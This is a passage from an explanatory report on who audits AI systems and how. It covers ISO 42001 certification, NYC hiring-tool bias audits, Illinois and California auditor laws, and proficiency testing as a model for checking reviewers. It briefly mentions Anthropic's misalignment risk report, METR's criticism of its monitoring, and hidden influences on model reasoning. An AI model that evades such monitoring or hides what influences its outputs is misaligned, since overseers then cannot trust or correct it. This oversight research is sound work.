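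UKAS gave BSI its first accreditation for certifying AI management systems. BSI announced this in November 2025, along with an accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body (BSI, 2025), and added an American one in March 2026 (BSI, 2026).

UKAS assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for AI. While developing its scheme, UKAS set up a technical committee and watched certifiers at work in Britain, the US, China and India. In September 2025 seven certifiers were close to finishing the accreditation process and another 12 were applying. LRQA, one of the seven, has since been accredited.

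UKAS assessed BSI, and BSI assessed Accelleo's management system. Neither assessment required anyone to decide whether any particular answer from Accelleo's software was right.

### What the auditors look at

NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the rules in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). In stage 1 of an audit, the auditors study the management system's design and decide whether the client is ready. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review of the business with its top managers. In stage 2, the auditors check that the client follows its own policies and that the system works. They return at least once a year, and the client needs a new certification audit in the third year.

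Suppose the auditors pick 20 loan memos, find a loan officer's signature on each and conclude that the bank follows its rule. The warehouse memo could be one of the 20. Its signature would show that somebody had read it, but the supermarket contract would still be missing.

The auditors wouldn't have time to look much deeper. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by Sensiba, a firm that advertises these audits, gives the standard's estimates of how long they take. An organisation with 126 to 175 people who use AI needs about nine auditor days, or 72 hours. At four hours per memo, auditors could check 18 of the 4,000 memos in the earlier bank example, with no time left for policies, interviews or the report.

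The rules make these limits fairly clear. Auditors must warn the client that they saw only a sample, and the certificate must state that it does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services. So the bank could not stamp "ISO 42001 certified" on the warehouse memo. It could still mention the certificate on its website, and some customers would probably assume that an expert had checked the bank's AI-written arguments.

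Certification can still improve individual arguments indirectly. The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. If several borrowers defaulted after losing their largest customer, the auditors might find that the bank's review procedure included no questions about customer contracts. Correcting that one procedure could improve thousands of memos. The auditors are not allowed to tell the bank how to correct it, because they would be judging their own advice at the next visit.

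### The competence of certification auditors

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, in the past five years, supervised by a more experienced auditor
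- continuing education

Every auditor must also know the terms, processes and risks of the client's business. The team as a whole needs to understand risk assessment, data quality, bias, algorithms and the law on AI. A team leader should have taken part in at least three complete audits under someone experienced in auditing AI management systems. Few people have that experience yet, so until 2027 a team leader may count three information security audits instead.

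The requirement for a background in technology makes sense for auditing a management system, but it would exclude some of the best people for auditing arguments. Someone who has lent money to warehouses for 20 years but never worked in IT could join the team only as a *technical expert*, who gives advice and must be accompanied by an auditor.

Certifiers must watch new auditors at work before authorising them. They then monitor the auditors through further visits, the auditors' reports, and feedback from clients or the market, though clients are unlikely to complain that an auditor found too little. Certifiers must also show that their methods of evaluating auditors are effective, but none of the clauses on competence requires a detection rate.

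Esther Mallowah of ICAEW, a British accountancy body, warns in its *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that people sometimes wrongly assume these rules are meant to cover every kind of AI audit.

### Exams for individuals

Individuals can also earn certificates. In September 2025, the UK government reported that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. PECB, which certifies auditors in many fields, now has UKAS accreditation for its Lead Auditor certificate in ISO/IEC 42001. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance, which is broader than auditing but attracts some of the same people.

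| | PECB Lead Auditor | ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | IAPP AI Governance Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirements | Five years' work, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of auditing; lower grades need less | An existing audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own for IT auditors | None |
| Exam | 80 multiple-choice questions in three hours, open book | 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours | 100 multiple-choice questions in just under three hours |
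| Content | The standard, and how to plan, run and close an audit | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit tools and techniques | Laws, standards, and governance of how organisations build and use AI |

Candidates in these exams have roughly two minutes per question, which is too short to read a long argument and find what is wrong with it. Multiple choice also makes omissions much easier to spot. A question could describe the warehouse loan and ask what the reviewer overlooked, but "the expiring supermarket contract" would have to be one of the answers, a hint that Park's readers did not have.

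ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports a panel discussion in which Cari Miller, an AI governance specialist, said her ISO/IEC 42001 credentials also show that she knows how to avoid conflicts of interest, design a targeted evaluation and choose which controls to test. Gareth James of EY argued that people who assure AI systems should have used such systems and helped to build them. Dan Howl of BCS wanted professionals to have a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability, the mathematics of updating a belief as evidence arrives. An auditor would need that to weigh Anthropic's four lines of evidence on misalignment together.

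Miller said no university course existed for the work, and she had to teach herself. In research for the British government, the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and often impractical. This training can be excellent, but outsiders cannot easily judge its quality.

### Why Britain began with people

In its September 2025 roadmap, the British government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It decided to start with the people.

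To certify a process, an outside body would check a method, such as a test for bias, and give it a quality mark. The government worried about cost and delay. In a 2021 survey about an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many companies stayed out because of the expense. AI suppliers may update their systems several times in that period. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, so a mark for one method might reveal little about the quality of the whole job.

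More fundamentally, the government worried that certifying a process could imply a consensus about good methods that did not exist. Suppose a firm gets a quality mark for reviewing loan memos by comparing every figure with the file, then learns that expired contracts cause more losses than wrong figures. It would want to change its method immediately, but the mark applies to the old one.

Accrediting assurance firms posed a different problem. Their services vary so much that it would be hard to write requirements to fit them all, and few suitable standards existed. The government thought accredited certification of management systems, like BSI's, was probably the most feasible option for the time being.

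Certifying people seemed more promising because it could give clients confidence in a firm's staff and give newcomers a recognised way into the work. It also lets methods change more easily, since a well-trained auditor can drop a test as soon as it proves useless. But examiners have to decide what a competent auditor knows, and nobody had agreed on that either. The government therefore wanted to write a code of ethics and a skills framework before creating any certificate. It suggested auditing as a good first specialism because it was more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

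It gave this work to a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing. The consortium did not start until June 2026 and, according to BCS, has an initial term of one year. Besides the code and the framework, BCS lists a process for registering practitioners, guidance on the information that assurance firms need from clients, and recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession.

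By late September, a year after the roadmap, the consortium had not finished either the code or the framework. *One year on* (2026), by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisers, described both as under way and noted that the field still had no agreed competency framework, clear career paths or professional body to uphold standards.

The core group's membership may influence what it writes. The group includes BCS, UKAS, BSI, the national measurement laboratory, a quality management institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body) and two independent experts on computing and AI. These members know a great deal about computers, standards and measurement, but the group has no bank, insurer, hospital or law firm. BSI sells certification and UKAS accredits certifiers, so both could gain if the profession came to rely on certificates.

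BCS has recognised the central skill. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in September that its members wanted people with the judgement to question an AI system's output (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). In a BCS survey, 35% of members called AI the biggest skills gap, and four in five wanted recognised ethical training or certification. The framework will be much more useful to reasoning auditors if it explains how to test the judgement Logan described.

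### Insurers and European notified bodies

Insurance could create demand for audits without new laws. At the ICAEW event, Miller suggested that insurers might refuse to cover some AI risks unless customers had certain safeguards. AIUC, an American company, already combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard, AIUC-1, and has partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants.

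An insurer that pays when an AI system causes harm has a better incentive to want strict audits than a bank that pays for a review of its own memos. But the insurer also wants to sell policies, and it could lose customers to a rival with an easier audit. It would also need years of claims records to tell whether the audits were any good, especially for ten-year loans.

The European Union relies on *notified bodies*, organisations that its member states designate to check certain products before sale. Under the EU's AI Act, these bodies must be independent of the companies they assess and may not advise them. They need enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of data, the relevant kinds of AI and the Act's requirements. The Act does not set minimum years of experience or require an exam, so the standard depends largely on how strictly national authorities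 judge each applicant.

Notified bodies will mainly check some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products like medical devices that already need an outside check. For most other uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, the developer assesses the system itself. The credit rule covers loans to individuals, so the system that wrote the warehouse memo would not count as high-risk merely because it assesses companies.

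The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU has moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The delay gives notified bodies more time to recruit, but they can't yet train staff on finished standards.

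### Keeping out bad auditors without freezing the method

Supporters of accreditation say it protects clients from unqualified firms. The news item *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* describes firms rushing to advertise AI audits in a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI benefits from this argument, but the danger is real because anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor.

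The accreditation rules also address several faults of the rating agencies before 2008, such as discussing a deal's assumptions with the bank that was paying them. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and someone who has advised a client should normally wait two years before auditing it. The people who audit a client may not also decide whether to grant its certificate. If a client withholds confidential information that the auditors need, the certifier must refuse to start the audit.

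Clients still pay their certifiers, and as more certifiers gain accreditation, clients will more easily find a lenient one. Accreditation could limit this by holding all certifiers to the same minimum standard, provided that UKAS and its foreign counterparts notice when one falls below it.

Critics also make a good argument that early accreditation could commit certifiers to a weak method. An accreditation body can confirm that certifiers apply a method competently and consistently, but if the method is weak, they will all miss the same errors. SEC staff face a similar limit with rating agencies. In Park's experiment, AI reviewers found far more omissions when given a list of error types than when asked a general question. If a standard had required the general question before that experiment, every accredited firm would have had to keep using it until a committee revised the standard. ISO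 normally reviews its standards only every five years.

One way to reduce this risk is to borrow *proficiency testing* from laboratory accreditation. An organiser sends many laboratories samples whose contents it already knows and compares their results. A laboratory can try a new technique, but wrong answers will count against it. Accreditation bodies could similarly send every firm of reasoning auditors the same loan files and AI-written memos, some with planted errors, and measure each firm's detection and false alarm rates.

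The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose one firm finds 40% of planted omissions and another finds 60%. With five planted omissions, the weaker firm would do at least as well as the stronger one about 37% of the time. With 50, this would happen about 3% of the time. The organiser would also have to write new memos for each round, because firms would remember the old ones and could train their AI tools on them.

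## The first laws that require AI audits or register AI auditors

ISO certification is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to apply. Lawmakers can make audits mandatory and decide who may sell them. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring audits of the largest AI developers, and California passed one requiring some AI auditors to register.

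### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or recommends people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement. Nobody who helped develop, distribute or use the tool qualifies. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. Someone could leave the vendor and start the audit the next day, provided they had never worked on the tool. The rules do not require any qualification, training or experience.

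The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group of candidates and divides it by the highest rate among the groups to get an *impact ratio*. In the city's example, a tool that screens CVs selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), which gives women a ratio of 0.98. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

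US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so under that law an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

A single selection can noticeably change the ratio for a small group. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's numbers.

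For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. This can miss differences in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and five women, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

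Under the rules, auditors also largely decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. The rules do not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

None of these calculations tests whether a recommendation makes sense. Suppose a tool recommends rejecting an applicant because she has never managed a team, although the second page of her CV describes six years of managing one. If the tool makes this kind of mistake equally often for every group, the audit will not detect it.

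### Checking the New York audits

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with the same software could therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

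Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. Fines for a single violation repeated daily could total at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Nearly all the ratios in the audits the students found were above 0.8, perhaps partly because employers with worse ratios did not publish them.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the content of 116 audits by 11 auditors, published between July 2023 and November 2024. Some contained plain errors, such as a selection rate that did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

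Some auditors used invented data, which the rules allow when an employer has too few real records. At least one generated the candidates' scores with a random number function. Random scores are about equal across groups, so nobody can learn anything about the tool from a good result. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Missing information was a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some candidates and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* more applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

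s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and half of the men, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40 in 150 and the ratio 0.53. If they were all women and it selected them all, the women's rate would be 90 in 150, higher than the men's.

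Under these extreme assumptions, the true value could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. Under the milder assumption that the missing candidates resembled the known ones in race and sex, it could have been below 0.8 for 28%. Yet one auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked race and sex data for the vast majority of candidates. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

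The city's own checks were weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

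Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, publication, and the independence of the auditors. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. The city mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

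The city had a formal investigation procedure and a technology office that could have helped, but it largely used neither. It has agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including using the technology office more. It declined to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations, saying that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources.

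These audits required little more than division, and many still contained mistakes. Judging a long argument is much harder, and a reader could not find the auditor's mistakes by recalculating a column of numbers.

### Annual audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the developers of the most advanced AI (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) contains the detailed rules, but it was filed seven weeks before the governor signed the law, so some details may have changed.

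Under the amendment, a developer needs an annual audit if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that built an equally capable model with less computing than that would not need one.

Each of these developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if one incident involving the developer's AI could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this part of the law, including whether it has followed its own framework.

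The amendment requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. New York City's law has no similar requirement. But the amendment does not set a minimum number of experts, a qualification or a test, so a firm that had hired a few specialists on short contracts might qualify. Audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have these for company accounts, but nobody has agreed on any for AI safety.

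Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the amendment does not stop it from hiring a more lenient one the following year. Unlike the SEC's 10% rule for credit ratings, the amendment does not limit the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one client.

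The access rules are much stronger than New York City's. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This access would have helped with Anthropic's summer risk report, where unpublished examples lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets but would make it hard to trace a premise through a 186-page argument.

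The auditor's report must cover the developer's internal controls, any material departures from the law, the methods used, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips an audit or breaks its own framework could pay up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

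Most of this auditing concerns compliance, not the quality of the developer's arguments. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will assess every new model before release and that a senior manager will review the assessment. The auditor finds both documents and reports that the developer complied, even though the assessment may have concluded that the risk was low because 15 employees said so in a badly worded survey. A developer can also make its audits easier to pass by promising less in its framework.

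The audit does cover one rule that might lead auditors to examine a developer's reasoning. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. To judge whether a statement such as "the risk is low" was reasonable, an auditor would have to read the argument for it and examine the evidence. But auditors could interpret the rule narrowly and look only for lies. METR accepted several of Anthropic's conclusions while finding the evidence inadequate, and a developer in that position might well pass such an audit.

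### California's register and its verifiers

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. One creates a register of auditors, and the other lets the state recognise independent verification organisations.

California's register of AI auditors opens by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term includes only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. If no California law required a bank to check its AI-written loan memos, someone could review the warehouse memo for the bank without registering.

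To register, auditors give their contact details, the laws they audit under, any certificates they hold, a description of up to 500 words and their standard procedure. They do not have to pass an exam or have their work inspected first. Only auditors who make claims about the accuracy of their methods must describe the basis for those claims. For example, an auditor who advertised a detection rate of 90% would have to explain where the figure came from.

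The rules on independence are fairly detailed:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence.
- Auditors may not evaluate systems or controls that they substantially designed, built or ran for the client.
- People working on an audit may not look for or accept a job with the client while it is under way.
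- A firm may not assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the audited matter as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

Under the last rule, METR could still hire someone like Benton straight from Anthropic, but could not use that person in a covered audit of their own recent work. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them accept a job there as soon as the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for one has a reason to soften criticism of the client.

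Firms must ensure that each audit team has the necessary knowledge and skills, including specialised expertise. The state lets the firm judge whether a team meets this requirement, although the agency in charge may adopt further standards of competence. Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence, team competence and reports by following the standards of their own profession. The accountancy board, not the AI agency, investigates complaints about them. Its discipline gives clients some protection, but an accountant's licence is not evidence that its holder can find a missing premise in a risk assessment.

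The client receives a report giving the results, their basis and possible remedies for any deficiency. Auditors who certify AI management systems may not suggest such remedies. The report must also list anything the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. For example, an honest auditor of the warehouse memo would have to state that they did not see the customer contracts. This requirement comes closest to helping with omissions, but it works only if the auditor realises that the contracts exist.

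The law does not require anyone to publish the report. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, but most will not see the work they would need to judge. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. The state's website must also say that registration is not an endorsement.

The second law does more to test auditors' competence. By January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating an auditor as an IVO, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of an AI system, have enough technical experts and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from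 competing AI companies.

Assessing risk involves more than checking compliance, so the criteria could include skill at judging arguments. The agency could ask applicants to review a risk report with planted errors, but the law does not require this. After designation, an IVO reports each year on its methods, funding and governance, but it does not have to report how many errors it finds or misses.

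No company has to hire an IVO. An early version of the bill gave developers a strong incentive to do so, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. If a model certified by an approved body later caused harm, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

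Legislators also narrowed what counts as a covered audit. A later version of the bill, as described by the California Assembly, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of legal compliance, but the final definition mentions only compliance.

CIO Dive reported that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the two laws a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. That seems right, but the laws' dates do not fit together well. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, when California will have only just published its criteria for IVOs, and a year before its register has to open.

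### Virginia's study and other proposals

Virginia has so far only ordered a study of whether to create such a system. Its legislature passed HB 797 in 2026 to have the Joint Commission on Technology and Science study independent verifiers, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* (Senate bill S 384) requires the same commission to study the risks of AI in Virginia, whether anyone can measure them, existing standards and methods, other states' experience and the cost, and to report by 1 November 2026.

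The commission must examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework for verifiers. A licence could be a stronger test than California's registration if applicants had to prove their skill, but the act does not specify what a licence would require. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The group advised on the Illinois law and testified for the California ones, so it is not a neutral observer.

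A federal law could replace some of the state rules. The Illinois amendment lets developers follow a federal law instead if it requires equivalent or stricter audits, among other conditions. OpenAI said in September that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, although it welcomed California's laws. Neither the draft Great American AI Act in Congress nor a New York bill on third-party verifiers has become law.

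The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also calls for outside assessment. Assessors criticised it for not defining who is qualified to do the work. They could profit from a definition that favoured them, but New York City's experience supports their complaint. The city defined independence for auditors but not competence, and some of the resulting audits contained basic mistakes.

### Who audits what

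| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Illinois, SB 315 | California, AB 1405 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | How often a hiring tool favours each group | Whether a large AI developer follows the law and its own framework | Controls a company needs to comply with state law | Risks of AI systems, if someone hires an IVO |
| Who may audit | Anyone impartial without certain ties | A firm without financial ties that has used AI safety experts | Registered auditors, with no test of competence | IVOs that meet criteria due by 2028 |
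| Who chooses and pays | The employer or the tool's vendor | The developer | Whoever orders the audit, often the audited company | Whoever hires the IVO, possibly the assessed company |
| Access | Not specified | All material reasonably needed, under security rules | No guaranteed access, but the report must list gaps | Not specified |
| Who sees the results | The public, in summary | The public and state officials, with redactions | The client | Not specified; the state gets a yearly report on methods |
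| Main penalty | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Removal from the register | Loss of designation |
| Does it cover reasoning? | No | Only indirectly, through the ban on misleading statements | Only if another law requires it | Possibly, depending on the criteria |

None of these laws would require anyone to read the warehouse memo. If a large developer built the underlying model, Illinois would require an audit of that developer, which may never learn that the memo exists. The bank decides whether to rely on the memo, and only the bank has the loan file.

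The laws also penalize different parties. New York City and Illinois can fine the company that needed the audit, which gives it a reason to get an audit but not to choose a thorough auditor. California can remove the auditor, which is more useful. But an auditor who follows every procedure and still misses a serious flaw may not have broken any rule, and nobody will know about the flaw unless another expert repeats the work.

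## The skills the cases point to

Some of New York's auditors made mistakes in simple division, but the reviewers at JPMorgan, Equitable Life and the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied mostly had enough technical skill. They more often lacked the habit of asking what a file leaves out, or the standing to get their objections acted on.

| Skill | A case that shows the need | How to test it |
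|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Cryptographers saw that the new attack gains speed from a number that the standards hold fixed | Questions about real files from the field |
| Spotting omissions | Lay readers caught far fewer omissions than contradictions | Memos that lack a premise found in the file |
| Tracing sources and recomputing results | JPMorgan's spreadsheet divided by a sum instead of an average | Files with wrong figures and misread sources |
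| Statistics | METR objected to a conclusion drawn from a small, badly worded survey | Judging how far given data support a claim |
| Knowing how models fail | Educated readers could rarely tell which steps had influenced a model | Designing a rerun that exposes a hidden influence |
| Directing AI checkers without deferring | Physicians dropped correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI | Reviews with an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong |
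| Stating the limits of an opinion | METR accepted a conclusion and called the evidence for it inadequate | Written opinions on files that cannot settle the question |
| Resisting pressure | JPMorgan's reviewers approved a process they considered prone to error | No good exam; count the decisions a reviewer has changed |

An experienced lender could learn to trace figures, use basic statistics and write a careful opinion. But few lenders will become experts on how language models fail, and few AI evaluators will learn what a warehouse contract normally contains. At the ICAEW event, Cari Miller called AI assurance a "team sport". She and Gareth James expected it to need data scientists, statisticians, lawyers, ethicists and people who know the client's industry. The warehouse memo needs at least a lender and an AI evaluator, with a contract lawyer on call. Resisting pressure depends on the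 employer as much as on character, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on approvals needs unusual courage to withhold one.

Members of a team may each assume that somebody else has looked. Several committees at one rating agency overlooked the same missing method for about five years. One member should therefore be responsible for making sure the file is complete, and a second reviewer should reach a conclusion before seeing the first one's. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) cites a European study of firearms examiners who checked a colleague's work. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The study could not show who was right, but a second reviewer who rarely disagrees with the first has little chance of finding errors.

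### What laboratories learned from testing people

CMS, the US agency that regulates laboratories, sets out rules for proficiency testing in its *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*. Laboratory staff must test the organiser's samples the same way and the same number of times as patients' samples, and may not send them to another laboratory. Most of these tests measure the laboratory as a whole, but US law also requires individual testing for people who check Pap smears (slides of cells from the cervix) for signs of cancer.

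The test went national in 2005, and 9% of the 12,831 people who took it that year failed at the first attempt (CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results*). Among pathologists who worked without a cytotechnologist, a specialist who screens the slides first, 33% failed. A physicians' group supported a bill to suspend the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smear Doctors Defend Know-How*. In 2025, 3% of 8,535 people failed, including 16% of the pathologists working alone (CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*).

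Higher pass rates do not prove that patients benefited. Crothers, Blond and Chmara (2014), who worked with one of the test's providers, knew of no solid evidence that the test had improved care. It removed hardly anyone directly, because more than 99% of participants passed within three attempts. But Crothers and colleagues thought it had discouraged the weakest group, pathologists who work alone, from practising. The number of these pathologists taking the test fell from 468 in 2005 to 183 in 2025, although they may have stopped for other reasons.

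The test was also too short. According to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee's *Summary Report* (2006), George Nagy of New York's health department argued that ten slides could not separate competent people from incompetent ones, and he proposed 40 to 60. The committee worried about the time staff would spend away from work and recommended 20 slides every three years.

Even experts had trouble agreeing on the right answers. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in which three specialists first agreed on each slide, and the organisers then checked whether at least 90% of ordinary participants put it in the right broad group. Over half of the slides the specialists called unsatisfactory did not meet the programme's criteria. Someone writing a seeded memo could just as easily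 plant an "error" that good lenders consider a reasonable judgement, so the organiser should try each one on experienced reviewers before using it to fail anybody.

An overall pass mark can hide a common weakness. *External quality assessment of COVID-19 real time reverse transcription PCR laboratories* reports that 93.4% of 953 Indian laboratories passed by getting at least four of five samples right, but 286 of them missed the same sample. An exam for reasoning auditors should report separately how well candidates detect omissions. Otherwise, a candidate who finds every wrong figure could pass without noticing that any contracts are missing.

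Repeated testing may help people improve. At three Ethiopian hospital laboratories, the failure rate fell from 40.3% in 2020 to 20.6% in 2022, according to *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services*. There was no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the tests.

### Planted weapons at airports

Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary work. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns at once whether they caught it, and the airport records each screener's detection rate. At many airports under EU rules, anyone who falls below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger,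 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images.

This does not mean that airports stop 88% of weapons. Fortune (2015) reported that undercover testers got weapons and explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The figures are not directly comparable, because covert tests cover more than reading X-ray images. Roth (2015), the inspector general responsible for such tests, told Congress that his office tested whole checkpoints and found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. In one attempt that Fortune describes, the fake explosive was taped to the tester's back, where no bag scanner would show it. Similarly, a reviewer who finds every planted error in a memo cannot catch a problem that only the customer contracts would reveal if the bank leaves them out of the file.

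Planting errors could also keep reviewers alert as AI systems make fewer mistakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which people's miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a rare letter among similar ones. Planting extra target letters, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real ones without raising false alarms. In earlier work described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets had increased both correct detections and false alarms.

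The benefit was narrow, however. When Becker's students looked for two different letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. Reading an argument differs from searching a picture, but a bank should probably vary the errors it plants, because reviewers who meet only planted arithmetic mistakes may learn to look only for those.

### Why 33 errors

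Suppose a bank wants reviewers who find 80% of errors and wants to keep out those who find only 60%. It decides that a 60% reviewer should have at most a 5% chance of passing the exam (the significance level) and an 80% reviewer an 80% chance (the power). A standard approximation gives the number of seeded errors, n:
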